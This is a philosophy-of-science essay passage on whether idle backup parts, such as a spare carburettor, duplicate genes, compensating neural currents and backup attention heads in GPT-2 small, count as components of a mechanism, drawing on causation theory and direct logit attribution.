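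They also remark that the process from input to output may have "built-in redundancies". A defender can read a dormant backup as one of these, though the remark does not require that reading. Their main example is the pair of kidneys, which they call "actively redundant". They add that removing a relevant component makes no difference if a backup is available. This explains why P is a component even though Y still occurs without it, but it leaves open whether B is one. Their account of relevance also requires a productive process, and in an intact run B adds nothing to Y. To count B as a component, the defender has to accept that being on a path that could carry the process is enough, which is easier to defend for a type of engine than for one particular journey.

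This objection applies less to the backup heads in GPT-2 small than to B, because ablating those heads does some damage even while the name movers are working. That is some reason to count them as components of the ordinary mechanism, but it depends on what they contribute now and would hold even if they never compensated for anything.

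## The view that a backup belongs to a separate mechanism of robustness

An engine can run with one carburettor or two, but only an engine with two keeps running when one clogs. That extra ability needs an explanation, and the spare is the obvious part to cite. The spare might therefore be a component of a different mechanism from the one that normally drives the car.

Nobody seems to defend this view of dormant parts at length. Gross (2015), in *The Relevance of Irrelevance*, describes a similar view in order to dispute it. In that view, a living thing has a core that works like a clock, and further machinery has evolved around the core to protect it from noise and damage. Gross finds a hint of this in the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who wrote in 2004 of "mechanisms that insure the robustness of a system" and listed system control, redundancy, modularity and decoupling. Gross allows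 that Kitano may not have intended the whole picture. The argument for this view of dormant parts has to come mostly from general claims about mechanisms.

### Two behaviours to explain

Reconstructed from those claims, the argument has four steps:

1. A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, so asking whether a part is a component makes sense only once the phenomenon is fixed.
2. "The system does the task" and "the system still does the task after losing a part" are different phenomena.
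3. While the primary works, the backup is not among the parts responsible for the first phenomenon. It is among the parts responsible for the second.
4. The backup is therefore a component of the second mechanism and not of the first.

Both sides accept the first step of the argument. Matthiessen describes in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology* how biologists characterise a phenomenon before they look for its mechanism, because the phenomenon guides the search.

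The toy system supports the second step. If we remove the backup B, the output Y still follows the input x, so the first phenomenon remains. But Y would no longer follow x if the primary P were lost. A system can therefore have one phenomenon without the other, which is a good reason to count them as two.

Someone who counts B as an ordinary component will object to the third step, since it takes "responsible for" in the strict sense. The argument can't refute that person's view. It is meant for people who already find it odd to call an idle part a component, and it lets them assign the part to a separate mechanism of robustness.

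The second step also does not establish the conclusion, because two phenomena can share one mechanism. Accelerating to 30 miles an hour and accelerating to 50 are different behaviours of a car, but the same parts produce both in much the same way. To establish two mechanisms, a defender has to show that explaining why the behaviour persists requires different parts, or the same parts doing different things.

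Matthiessen takes from Carl Craver and Lindley Darden a distinction between three ways a mechanism can relate to a phenomenon. It can produce the phenomenon at the end of a process, underlie it as the working parts of a whole, or maintain it by counteracting whatever would push it off course. Robustness seems to fit the third, but Matthiessen holds that a cell's network of genes and proteins both underlies the cell's behaviour and maintains it. So the distinction doesn't by itself show that there are two mechanisms.

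### What the second mechanism has to contain

A spare carburettor has to stay off until the first one fails and then switch on, because running it all the time would flood the engine. An explanation of why the engine keeps running as before therefore has to include the spare, something that holds it back while the first carburettor works, and something that detects the failure.

In the toy system, the connection from P to B both keeps B off while P works and turns B on when P fails. B follows the rule max(0, x − P), so it stays at 0 while P is at full output and rises by the same amount that P falls. Suppose this connection sticks, so that B receives the same signal whatever P does. The table gives the results when x is 1.

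| Output of P | B | Y | Y if the signal sticks at 1 | Y if the signal sticks at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the signal sticks at 1, B never comes on and Y falls as P falls. If it sticks at 0, B is always on and Y is too high until P fails completely. Y stays at 1 throughout only if the connection works.

P therefore belongs to both mechanisms. It delivers the output in the first and restrains B in the second, where it also supplies whatever part of the output B does not during a partial failure.

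P is a component of the mechanism that copes with its loss, even though it does nothing once it is gone. A robust system is remarkable because Y is the same before and after the loss, and nobody can explain that without mentioning P and how it keeps B inactive. If the phenomenon were only what happens after the loss, P could be left out. B and the step that adds up the outputs would be enough, and even the connection between P and B would be unnecessary, since Y is 1 in the bottom row with the signal stuck at 0. But that phenomenon is just the ordinary behaviour with B in P's place.

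The second mechanism contains everything in the first, plus B and the connection. Separate mechanisms can share parts, as a car's starter motor and radio share a battery. But here the first mechanism lies wholly inside the second, so "separate" is slightly misleading. One could equally describe a single mechanism that includes B and covers a wider range of conditions.

### Responsive backup circuits

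Biologists have looked for arrangements like this among duplicate genes, which arise when a gene is copied and both copies persist. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Backups for the Gene Team*, an account of work from 2005, up to 80% of yeast genes have potential stand-ins elsewhere in the genome. Ran Kafri, Arren Bar-Even and Yitzhak Pilpel disputed many researchers' assumption that a gene and its stand-in were active together.

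*The regulatory utilization of genetic redundancy through responsive backup circuits* (Kafri, Levy and Pilpel, 2006) added an evolutionary puzzle. Duplicate genes protect an organism against mutations, but that protection should also make them short-lived, since losing one copy does little harm. Yet some pairs have kept their overlapping functions for around 100 million years, which suggests that the overlap is useful.

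*Genetic Redundancy* (Kafri, Springer and Pilpel, 2009) describes a circuit for which this view would be useful. Two duplicates, α and β, do the same molecular job, and α directly or indirectly represses β. The output is the sum of the two proteins. If α falls, the repression weakens and β rises to compensate. This circuit is the same as the toy system, with P and B renamed α and β.

Their main example is *MyoD* and *Myf5*, two genes that control the development of skeletal muscle and are active in separate cell lineages. Mutations in *MyoD* cause the *Myf5* lineage to multiply, which raises the total amount of Myf5. Signals between cells communicate the loss of *MyoD*, so the components of this backup arrangement would have to include those signals as well as the two genes.

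The best systematic evidence comes from DeLuna, Springer and colleagues (2010), in *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion*. They attached a fluorescent marker to one protein of each yeast pair, then grew ordinary cells and cells without the partner gene in the same culture and compared their brightness. Of the 202 proteins they could measure accurately, 29 changed significantly when the partner was missing. Twenty-three rose, by a median factor of 1.7 and in one case by a factor of more than 20. Deleting unrelated genes produced no significant response, so the effect was specific to the partner.

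One of their cases involves *LYS20* and *LYS21*, two genes that help make the amino acid lysine. Yeast lacking both genes dies in a minimal medium unless it is given lysine. In the minimal medium, deleting *LYS21* raised the level of the Lys20 protein, but adding lysine abolished the rise. Similarly, the level of Hxk1, an enzyme that helps break down glucose, rose strongly after the loss of its partner when the cells fed on glucose, but did not rise when they fed on ethanol. The cell's response therefore depends on a need for the missing function, and the absence of the gene is not enough to trigger it.

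Another kind of compensation, called transcriptional adaptation, has a different trigger. Cells copy a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), from which they make the protein, and they destroy mRNA that contains certain faults. In transcriptional adaptation, this destruction raises the activity of similar genes. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* (2024) reports a case in zebrafish, where mutations in the gene *appb* made two related genes more active. The increase required the breakdown of the faulty mRNA and did not depend on the amount of Appb protein. According to *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (2025), mutant genes that yield no RNA do not cause this response, though researchers still debate the exact trigger.

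Transcriptional adaptation is probably the strongest biological support for a second mechanism, because it has parts of its own. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (2026) identifies one of them, the protein ILF3, which links the decay of mRNA outside the nucleus to the activity of genes inside it. A biologist might have to mention ILF3 to explain why an animal copes with a broken copy of a gene, but would have no obvious reason to mention it when explaining what the gene's protein normally does.

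In other cases, the primary itself restrains the backup, as in the toy system. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* (2025) cites an example from mice, in which the ribosomal protein Rpl22 binds to the mRNA of its partner, *Rpl22l1*, and destabilises it. Losing Rpl22 therefore removes the restraint.

Some redundant pairs may lack such a circuit. DeLuna and colleagues point out that a partner's ordinary level may be enough to cover a loss without rising. Kafri and colleagues had treated differences in when two duplicates are active as a sign of a responsive circuit, but DeLuna and colleagues found responses more often in pairs with similar patterns of activity, so the sign seems unreliable. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* (2026) reports no widespread rise in the expression of a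 gene's partners in wild yeast carrying one damaged copy of that gene, though those cells still had a working copy and so may have had little to compensate for. Where a partner does cover a loss at its usual level, nothing restrains the partner beforehand or detects the loss, so the supposed second mechanism consists only of the partner and whatever it normally works with.

### Explaining why nothing changes

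Explanations of robustness are unusual because they must account for a change that does not happen. Gross thinks this causes trouble for accounts like Craver's, which identify relevant parts by what changes when somebody manipulates them. When altering a part makes no difference, such accounts allow two responses. One is to dismiss the part as irrelevant, like the colour of a clock's spring. The other is to look for further dependence relations that explain the stability, as physiologists do when they cite insulin and glucagon to explain steady blood sugar. The idea of a separate robustness mechanism is a response of the second kind.

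Gross argues that some explanations also have to cite what the behaviour does not depend on. His simplest example is a protein that a cell makes at a constant rate σ and breaks down at a rate proportional to its concentration X, with δ as the constant of proportionality:

dX/dt = σ − δX

If the concentration starts at X₀, then at time t it is

X(t) = (X₀ − σ/δ)e^(−δt) + σ/δ.

The first term shrinks towards zero, so the concentration settles at σ/δ. The two rates explain why it settles at that value, and changing either would change the value. The concentration returns to the same value after a disturbance because that value does not depend on X₀. For Gross, this independence is part of the explanation, and listing more things on which the concentration depends does not replace it.

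Something similar happens in the toy system. As long as P is between 0 and x,

Y = P + (x − P) = x,

and P cancels. The cancellation also shows why P is unlike the colour of the spring. Y depends on P in two ways, directly and through B, and the two effects are equal and opposite. An adequate explanation of the robustness has to give both effects and the range over which they cancel. If P rose above x, B could not go below 0 and Y would rise too.

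In this case the separate-mechanism view can accept everything Gross asks for, because two ordinary dependences explain the non-dependence. He also has cases that are harder for this view, in which the robustness is part of how the basic behaviour works. For example, frog egg cells respond to the hormone progesterone by either maturing fully or not maturing at all. James Ferrell and Eric Machleder found that the enzyme p42 MAPK was either more than 90% activated or less than 10%, even at intermediate doses. A positive feedback loop, through which the active enzyme promotes its own activation, helps to keep a cell off below a threshold. Above the threshold, the loop switches the cell on, and the cell stays on even if the hormone goes away. The switch itself depends on the feedback that makes it robust.

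A model of segmentation in fruit-fly embryos supports the same conclusion. George von Dassow and colleagues found that the simplest version of the network that worked was already robust. They had expected the core of the network to be fragile, and had planned to find out which additions made it robust. They tried 240,000 random settings of the model's 48 parameters, and 1,192 of them, about 1 in 200, gave the right pattern. With so many parameters, that rate means a random value for any one of them had roughly a 90% chance of being compatible with the pattern.

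These examples suggest testing whether a robustness mechanism is separate by asking whether someone could remove the robustness and keep the behaviour. This is possible in the toy system, where the rest of the system still works after B is deleted, but not in the frog's egg. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are closer to B. The smaller circuit that Wang and colleagues ran without them closely matched the intact model's score, although ablating the heads in the full model does some damage.

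However, Gross's cases count less against the view than they seem to, because neither involves the loss of a part. The fly network tolerates different parameter values, and the frog's egg tolerates different doses of a hormone. Boone would probably class much of this as ordinary stability, like an engine's tolerance of different mixtures of air and fuel. Gross also claims only that some biological robustness lacks a separate mechanism, and he leaves room for mechanisms that evolved to provide robustness.

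### Networks that rearrange themselves

In Edwards and Palsson's E. coli study, the cell could grow without any one of 41 reactions. Blocking one of these reduced growth by less than 5% in 32 cases and by more in the other nine. The cell compensated through changes across its network rather than by switching to a duplicate, which biologists call distributed robustness. For instance, when its usual route for making NADPH is blocked, the cell greatly increases the flow through a reaction that normally makes little of it.

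A cell's growth rate does not show how much its metabolism has changed after a gene is deleted. In *Genome-scale analysis to the impact of gene deletion on the metabolism*, Xu, Sun and Yu (2009) simulated deleting 1,261 E. coli genes one at a time and scored each deletion by how much it redistributed the flow of chemicals. They identified 195 genes with a large effect, more than the number the simulated cell needed to grow, so some of the deletions that rearrange metabolism most still leave the cell able to grow.

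The separate mechanism is hard to identify here. It would contain one set of reactions if the bacterium lost its usual NADPH route, and a different set if it lost another reaction. All of these reactions belong to the metabolism by which the bacterium feeds and grows.

Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of science, argued in 2008 and 2009 that rearrangements like this threaten modularity, a basic assumption of causal reasoning. A system is modular if an experimenter can disrupt one causal relation in it without changing the others. Boone illustrates this with a mousetrap. Normally the catch and the holding bar fix the hammer's starting position. If somebody pulls the hammer back by hand instead, that relation no longer holds, but the spring still drives the hammer as before. The toy system is modular too, since removing P leaves B's rule and the adding step unchanged.

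Mitchell's evidence comes from genes that researchers can delete without visible effect. She puts these at up to 30% of knockouts, though Boone cites other estimates of 10 to 15%. She argues that if deleting every copy of a gene has no effect, the network may have reorganised so that the remaining genes interact in new ways. Researchers would then be observing the reorganised network and would learn little about the normal one. She concludes that biology needs new concepts of causation and new methods for such systems. Her argument would also be a problem for anyone who hopes to distinguish the ordinary mechanism from the robustness mechanism by removing parts, because each removal might alter both.

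Boone's first reply is that many of these deletions do have effects that nobody has noticed yet. Mice without the melanocortin 5 receptor seemed normal in a long series of tests, until researchers made them swim for three minutes in an unrelated experiment and saw that they stayed wet longer. Their coats held nearly twice as much water because certain glands were not working properly. The German Mouse Clinic tested more than 80 lines of mice with deleted genes and found previously unknown traits in 95% of them. Assuming modularity encourages biologists to keep looking for such effects.

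The second reply is that some systems do compensate, but many of them do so through feedback. Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, respond to a strong input with a burst of electrical spikes. The burst depends on a small net inward current after the first spike, and sodium is normally the main contributor to that current. In 2005, Andrew Swensen and Bruce Bean reduced the sodium current with a fast-acting toxin, and the cells kept bursting. The first spike was lower and the voltage after it more negative, which cut the outward potassium currents by about half. This largely offset the loss of inward current.

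This result is compatible with modularity, though it looks like a violation because experimenters intervened on the sodium current and the potassium current changed. Boone points out that the potassium channels still respond to voltage by the same rule. Altering the sodium current alters the voltage, which alters the potassium current, and modularity permits such downstream changes.

Swensen and Bean also studied mice without the gene for one type of sodium channel. Their Purkinje cells also burst, but relied on more calcium current and a potassium current that responded less to calcium. This time one of the rules had changed. Boone answers that the rule changed gradually, probably through feedback that the deletion triggered, so this change is also downstream. He makes the same point about the spider that loses a leg and gradually recovers.

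The reply works well for the toxin but less well for the missing gene. If every later change in a rule counts as downstream of the intervention, it is hard to see what could violate modularity except a change with no cause. Boone partly grants this when he says that a system may be modular only on some timescales, and that an instrument too slow to catch the feedback would record an apparent violation. Experimenters can still use his approach, because measurements made immediately after a removal show the ordinary mechanism with a part missing, and later ones show the repair. When a spare takes over instantly, as B does, there is no time to measure the mechanism before the repair. Boone regards this kind of redundancy as only a minimal challenge to modularity, because the experimenter can remove both parts together.

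### Explanation by the pattern of connections

When a system has no identifiable spare and no signal that would activate one, the shape of the whole network may explain its robustness. The philosopher Philippe Huneman calls this topological explanation. Brigandt, Green and O'Malley (2017), in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, describe his account of robustness in scale-free networks, where most points have only one or a few connections and a small number of hubs have very many. (The proportion of points with k connections falls off as a power of k.) A point removed at random usually has few connections, and losing it seldom matters, so the network survives most losses but is vulnerable to an attack on its hubs. Similarly, HIV does so much harm because the cells it attacks form the narrow centre of a bow-tie-shaped network of immune signals.

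This kind of explanation lists no activities and traces no process from start to finish, so Huneman contrasts it with mechanistic explanation. If he is right about a particular network, the question of which mechanism contains the backup may not arise there. The pattern explains why losses in general do little harm, without reference to anything that compensates for a particular loss.

The two approaches compete only over the general question. Topology may explain why a bacterium survives most single losses, but it can't explain why deleting *LYS21* raises Lys20 in one medium and not in another. Even in a small system, the same connections can produce robustness or fragility, depending on what the parts do. Suppose that B's rule in the toy system were x × P instead of max(0, x − P). Every connection would be the same, and Y would still follow x, though at twice the size. But removing P would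 now silence B as well, and Y would fall to 0.

The explanation also depends on facts about the network. Brigandt and colleagues report disputes over whether gene networks are scale-free, and note that a network diagram often combines interactions that never occur at the same time or place. This is a particular problem for backups, because a static diagram can show a connection that is always in use the same way as one that is used only after a failure.

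### A mechanism for every kind of damage

If surviving the loss of P is one phenomenon, surviving the loss of another part is a second, and surviving both losses is a third. An experimenter could remove about 67 million groups of heads from the 26 in the published circuit for GPT-2 small. Anyone who assigns a mechanism to each phenomenon seems to need a robustness mechanism for every group whose loss the model survives.

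The Purkinje cell makes the problem worse. Bursting persisted when either the toxin or the missing gene reduced the sodium current, but the cell compensated differently in each case. A description such as "bursting survives a loss of sodium current" therefore covers two kinds of compensation. Transcriptional adaptation requires an even finer distinction, because a mutation that leaves faulty mRNA can trigger it, while one that leaves no RNA does not.

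A defender can reject this way of counting. If the same parts respond to many kinds of damage by the same process, one mechanism handles them all. The toy system's response to P at 0.9, 0.4 and 0 is a single process, and so is the Purkinje cell's response to different doses of toxin, up to the dose at which bursting fails. Counted by process, the Purkinje cell has two robustness mechanisms for its sodium current, one fast and one slow, which is about what a physiologist would say.

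The reply succeeds but weakens the original argument, which began from the claim that different phenomena have different mechanisms. The reply instead sorts mechanisms by which parts respond and how. By that standard, the difference between "does the task" and "still does the task after a loss" isn't enough to establish two mechanisms, and the defender has to find a difference in the working parts. Transcriptional adaptation has such a difference, but a pair of duplicates that carry on at their usual levels may not.

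### Backups as by-products

A part can compensate for a loss even if nothing in the system exists for that purpose. The amount of a protein in a cell fluctuates all the time, and if β rises whenever α dips, the total stays steady. Kafri and colleagues suggest that evolution may have kept some of the circuits they describe because they steady the total in this way, and that compensation for a lost gene may be "merely a side effect".

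*A Mechanistic Basis for the Coordinated Regulation of Pharyngeal Morphogenesis* (2009) describes an even simpler redundancy in roundworms. LIN-35 acts on gene transcription and UBC-18–ARI-1 acts on protein stability, but both keep levels of SUP-35 low. This shared target is enough to explain why the two regulators are redundant, and the explanation includes no part that detects the loss of either. *Spurious transcription factor binding* (2014) raises the question of whether redundancy is an adaptation or a side effect, citing a finding that up to about 45% of the metabolic reactions in E. coli and yeast are individually dispensable under several nutritional conditions.

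By-products can still have mechanisms under the minimal definition, which requires only that the parts be responsible for the phenomenon, even if nobody designed them for it and natural selection did not favour them because of it. The worm's two regulators are responsible for the fact that losing one does little harm.

The by-product cases cast doubt on the claim that the backup belongs to the second mechanism and not to the first. If α fluctuates from hour to hour, β makes up the shortfall each time, just as B supplies 0.6 when P delivers 0.4. β is then a working component of whatever keeps a healthy cell's output steady, so it is not dormant. The potassium channels in a Purkinje cell are an even clearer case, since they help to shape the current in every ordinary burst. The spare carburettor has no such everyday role, so if it belongs to any mechanism while the first carburettor is running,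 it more naturally belongs to the mechanism of robustness.

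## The view that a backup is a background condition or an idle part

While the first carburettor works, the spare supplies no fuel, so perhaps it belongs to no mechanism then. Nobody seems to argue explicitly for this view of dormant parts. Strand and Oftedal come closest, because they want a backup gene not to count as a cause in the normal case, but they are writing about causes, not components.

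The view can rest on any of three claims: that the spare is an enabling condition, like the engine's oil; that it is a circumstance we hold fixed while explaining something else; or that it is an idle part, which sits under the bonnet but plays no role in this journey. An argument for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

### Enabling conditions

An engine seizes without oil, yet people usually take the oil for granted when they explain how engines work. Klein, in *Mechanisms, resources, and background conditions*, reports that Craver recognises a background condition by two marks. First, its link to the mechanism's behaviour runs one way. Losing the oil changes how the engine runs, but pressing the accelerator doesn't change whether there is oil. Second, the link is unspecific, because a lack of oil makes everything break down rather than adjusting the engine's behaviour.

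Some fuels lack these marks, although they don't seem to be working parts either. Forming a long-term memory uses glucose, which comes largely from glycogen in brain cells called astrocytes. Forming memories depletes the glycogen, and depleting it experimentally causes amnesia, so the dependence runs both ways. It is also graded, since a little depletion causes a little deficit. Klein therefore distinguishes two kinds of component. Mechanical parts, such as fuel injectors, persist and do particular jobs, while resources, such as petrol and glycogen, are what the mechanical parts use. Klein compares both with background conditions on seven features, which are meant as typical and not as strict definitions:

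| Feature | Mechanical part | Resource | Background condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacts with few other things | Yes | No | No |
| Its material matters to the explanation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matters as an individual | Yes | No | No |
| Varies during the period explained | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has specific effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has systematic effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passes the two-way test | Yes | Yes | No |

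An idle spare carburettor fits none of these columns. Like a mechanical part, it connects to few other parts, its material hardly matters, and a mechanic can point to it as a particular device. But like a background condition, it stays the same throughout an ordinary journey. Removing the idle spare has no effect on the engine, whereas removing the oil has a crude one. The spare isn't an enabling condition either, because it isn't enabling anything yet.

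The spare carburettor isn't a resource like petrol either. Some petrol also sits idle, since a driver who arrives with ten litres in the tank could have set off with ten litres less. But nobody asks whether those ten litres belonged to the mechanism, because any of the petrol might have been left over. Klein makes the general point that one portion of a resource is as good as another. The two carburettors have different places in the system, so it makes sense to ask whether the spare itself belongs to the mechanism.

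Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, offers another account of background conditions that comes closer to fitting the spare. He treats a background condition as something in its default state, the state we expect it to stay in unless something interferes. Suppose an assassin poisons a man's coffee and the man dies. His death depends both on the poison and on the normal digestion that carried it into his blood, but only the poisoning departs from a default. Hitchcock calls the death's dependence on digestion "parasitic", because without the poison the death wouldn't depend on digestion, and he leaves open whether digestion is a genuine cause.

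The spare is plausibly switched off by default, and the engine depends on its being off, since running both carburettors at once would flood it. But the engine only needs to receive no second supply of fuel, and removing the spare from the car would ensure that just as well. So the background condition is the spare's inactivity, which doesn't make the spare itself any more necessary.

### Circumstances held fixed

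Scientists who test one variable usually try to keep the others at their normal values. Strand and Oftedal base their notion of restricted causal relevance on this practice. X is a restricted cause of Y if some change in X would change Y when we hold every variable that is not on the relevant path from X to Y at its normal value. Their broad notion, which every backup satisfies, also lets us hold those other variables at abnormal values.

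When x is 1 in the toy system, P is normally 1, and B and N are normally 0. The table shows what happens when we remove one part and hold others fixed.

| Part removed | Other parts | Y |
|---|---|---|
| B | P held at 1 | 1 |
| N | P held at 1, B held at 0 | 1 |
| P | B free to respond | 1 |
| P | B held at 0 | 0 |

The backup B makes no difference to the output Y while the primary component P has its normal value, so B is not a restricted cause. Whether P is a restricted cause depends on how we treat B. If P is lost and B can respond, B rises to 1 and the output stays the same. If we hold B at 0, the output falls to 0, so P is a restricted cause. The definition permits holding B at 0 because P affects Y along two paths, one direct and one through B. When we test the direct path, we have to hold B at 0 because B is not on that path.

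The test gives this result only if the changes we consider are removals. If we force B up to 1 while P is at 1, Y becomes 2, so B passes too, and forcing N up to 1 has the same effect. This problem doesn't arise for Strand and Oftedal's duplicate genes, whose variables record only whether each gene is present, but another one does. They suppose that both genes are normally present, and they want only the first to count as a restricted cause. If we delete the first gene and require only that the second stay present, the second takes over and the first fails the test. To get the intended answer, we have to hold the second gene's activity at its normal level, which we can't learn from deletions alone.

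A critic could also object to holding B at 0. In a toy system with P missing, B's rule makes B rise, so B stays at 0 only if somebody forces it to. The critic could say that B's normal behaviour is to follow this rule, which gives 0 only while P works. A defender can reply that experimenters do create such systems, as Gong and colleagues did when they removed the name movers and froze the likely backups. Still, "normal" could refer to a part's output or to its rule, and P's status depends on which we hold fixed.

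Restricted relevance works well for kidneys. If P and B each deliver half the output, removing P while holding B at its normal 0.5 reduces Y to 0.5. Removing B while holding P at 0.5 has the same effect, so both parts meet the criterion. This distinguishes the parallel arrangement from the idle spare, which removals alone could not do.

It fails, however, for Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two identical circuits. If we hold one circuit at its normal working state and remove the other, the model still answers correctly. Neither circuit is then a restricted cause, although together they produce the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a remedy from Hitchcock's earlier work for cases like this, such as two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. The remedy holds other variables at possible values as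 well as actual ones. If we suppose that one child never threw, the other child's throw makes a difference. But if we suppose that P is 0, B also makes a difference, so without a further restriction the remedy counts the spare as a cause again.

### Bystanders and preemption

Klein gives the example of a wombat that crawls into an engine compartment and falls asleep. The wombat doesn't become a component of the engine, and a theory of components must exclude it even if it interacts with the engine in various ways. Running the engine has no reliable effect on the wombat, and poking the wombat has no consistent effect on the engine.

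The idle spare responds reliably when the first carburettor fails, so it is not a bystander in this full sense. The inert part N is closer to the wombat. A defender need only claim that the spare is a bystander on this journey. The best support for that claim comes from cases of what philosophers call preemption, in which one cause acts before a spare cause can.

In one of Hitchcock's examples, Assassin poisons a victim's coffee and the victim dies. If Assassin hadn't done it, a second poisoner called Backup would have. Let A be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if Backup does, and D be 1 if the victim dies:

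- A = 1
- B = 1 − A
- D = 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise

These equations match the toy system when x is 1, with A in place of P and D in place of Y. The victim would have died even if Assassin had not acted, yet we judge that Assassin caused the death and that Backup did not. Hitchcock's earlier theory explains this judgement by holding B at its actual value of 0, as in the last row of the table above. If neither Assassin nor Backup had poisoned the coffee, the victim would have lived. But with A at 1, the victim dies whatever Backup does.

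The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes early preemption from late preemption. In early preemption, something cuts the spare process short before the main one finishes, as when one assassin lowers his gun because he sees another pull the trigger. In late preemption, the spare process is cut short only because the main one has already produced the effect, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle and Billy's flies through the space where it stood. B and the spare carburettor fit early preemption, since neither starts. Strand and Oftedal model duplicate genes on late preemption, but that model would better suit a backup gene that is always active but has no work left to do.

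The argument for excluding the spare is that an explanation of an event should cite what produced it. A coroner explaining the victim's death would describe Assassin's poison and have no reason to list Backup as part of how the man died. Likewise, someone explaining why the engine ran this morning should cite the carburettor that fed it, not the spare.

Hitchcock's account also helps a defender answer the objection that leaving out backups leads to bad predictions. He separates the causes of a particular event from what he calls its causal structure, the whole pattern of what would happen under different conditions. The equations above describe that structure, including Backup, and are enough to predict what would happen if somebody stopped Assassin. We need judgements about particular causes for other purposes, such as deciding after the fact who was responsible. A defender can therefore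 keep B in the equations, predict correctly what removing P will do, and still deny that B helped to make Y equal 1.

The argument suits a question about one journey better than a question about a type of engine, because a diagram of an engine design is closer to the equations than to a finding about what caused a single event. Similarly, a biologist who diagrams the neural circuit that worms use to reverse is usually not trying to establish which neurons were responsible for one particular reversal.

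### Removing the primary also changes nothing

A simpler argument for excluding the spare carburettor is that the car drives just as well without it. But if the spare is in place, the car also drives just as well without the first carburettor. The same reasoning would therefore exclude both, leaving nothing in the mechanism to mix the fuel with air.

This problem arises in practice in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers did slightly less damage than removing the backups. Anyone who excluded a group of heads because removing it did little damage would therefore have a slightly stronger case for excluding the name movers than the backups.

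We could get the desired answer by removing the first carburettor with the spare disabled, but removing the spare with the first still working. This works only because it treats the two parts differently. If we also tested the spare with the first carburettor disabled, the spare would pass. To justify treating the parts differently, we must already know which one is the spare, and in the toy system we know this only from looking inside it while it is intact.

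Philosophers have tried other ways to pick out the cause that did the work:

- **Small adjustments.** Strand and Oftedal consider the idea that slight changes to the real cause lead to slight changes in the effect, while slight changes to the backup do nothing. This works for a spare carburettor that comes on only after a complete failure, because adjusting the first one changes the mixture. It doesn't work in the toy system, where lowering P to 0.9 makes B supply 0.1 and leaves Y at 1. As Strand and Oftedal point out, it also fails when the effect either happens or doesn't, so that small changes to its cause usually make no difference.
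- **Steps in a chain.** David Lewis, whose 1973 theory started much of this debate, looked for an event between cause and effect. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second has stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. In the toy system, we could block P's output after B has read it but before it reaches the sum. B would stay at 0 and Y would fall to 0. This method fails for Suzy and Billy, because even with Suzy's rock in mid-air, the bottle would break without it.
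- **The same process without the spare.** Lewis later suggested comparing Suzy's throw with an identical throw on a day when Billy is absent. The bottle's breaking depends on her throw on that day, and the process is the same on both days, so her throw counts as a cause on both. Similarly, P would make an obvious difference in a system that had no B.

Lewis's two methods favour P because a causal chain runs from P to the output and none runs from B. A defender of this view might do better to argue directly that B is excluded because it contributes nothing to the output, regardless of what happens when someone removes it.

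### Actual contribution as the reason

On this version of the view, a part is a component if it helps to produce the behaviour in normal running. In the toy system, P supplies the whole output and B supplies none. Two kidneys both count, and so do two identical circuits that each do the whole job, because both are active in producing the behaviour. Craver and colleagues offer some support because their account of relevance requires a productive process. But they admit that philosophers have not settled what production is, and they hope for an account that covers parts that work by inhibiting or disconnecting others.

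A part can be very active without contributing to the output, so "idle" in this view has to mean making no contribution. Suppose B always copies x, and a selector passes on P's value whenever P is working. B is then as active as P, but its output isn't used while P is working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from Lewis, in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance because they obey the senior officer. B would look like a component in a record of its activity, but not in a record of where the output came from.

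Passive components are harder to accommodate. The bicycle's bottom bracket, which Craver and colleagues count as a component, adds no push of its own. A defender could say that a part belongs if it contributes to the behaviour or if the behaviour fails without it. This rule would include the bracket and exclude B, but it would also include engine oil, so the defender would need Craver's marks of a background condition to exclude the oil. The combined rule is workable but looks designed to fit the cases.

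A more serious difficulty arises when x is 0, because P, B and N are then all 0 and none contributes to Y. If we judged components by one run, P would be a component when x is 1 and an idle part when x is 0. To avoid this, a defender can reply that the phenomenon is Y following x, so we have to look at both inputs. That seems right, but P then counts at x = 0 because of what it would do at another input. A critic will ask why B should not count at P = 1 because of what it would do at another value of P. The best answer is that x varies in ordinary use, while the loss of P is damage, which the phenomenon does not include. So even this version of the view depends on a choice of conditions that we cannot make from the record of a single run.

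### Direct logit attribution

Researchers can measure one kind of contribution in a language model without removing anything. What each attention head adds to the model's running total is a list of numbers, called a vector. At the end, the model rescales the total and compares it with a vector for each word in its vocabulary to get that word's score. Because the total is a sum, the score is also a sum, with one term for each part that added something. Direct logit attribution calculates these terms. Leaving out some fixed adjustments, a head's contribution to the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John" is

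c = o · (u_Mary − u_John) / s.

Here o is the vector that the head adds at the last word, u_Mary and u_John are the vectors for the two names, and s is the rescaling factor on that run. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, s is 1, and the vectors for "Mary" and "John" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A head that adds (3, 1) contributes 3 − 1 = 2 towards "Mary". One that adds (1, 3) contributes −2, and one that adds (2, 2) contributes 0.

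This method closely parallels reading off P = 1 and B = 0 in the intact toy system. Nobody ablates anything, so nothing prompts the backups to respond, and the method credits a name mover with a contribution that its backups would hide in an ablation experiment. A defender of exclusion can therefore use it to count the primary component and leave out the backup, which removals did not make possible.

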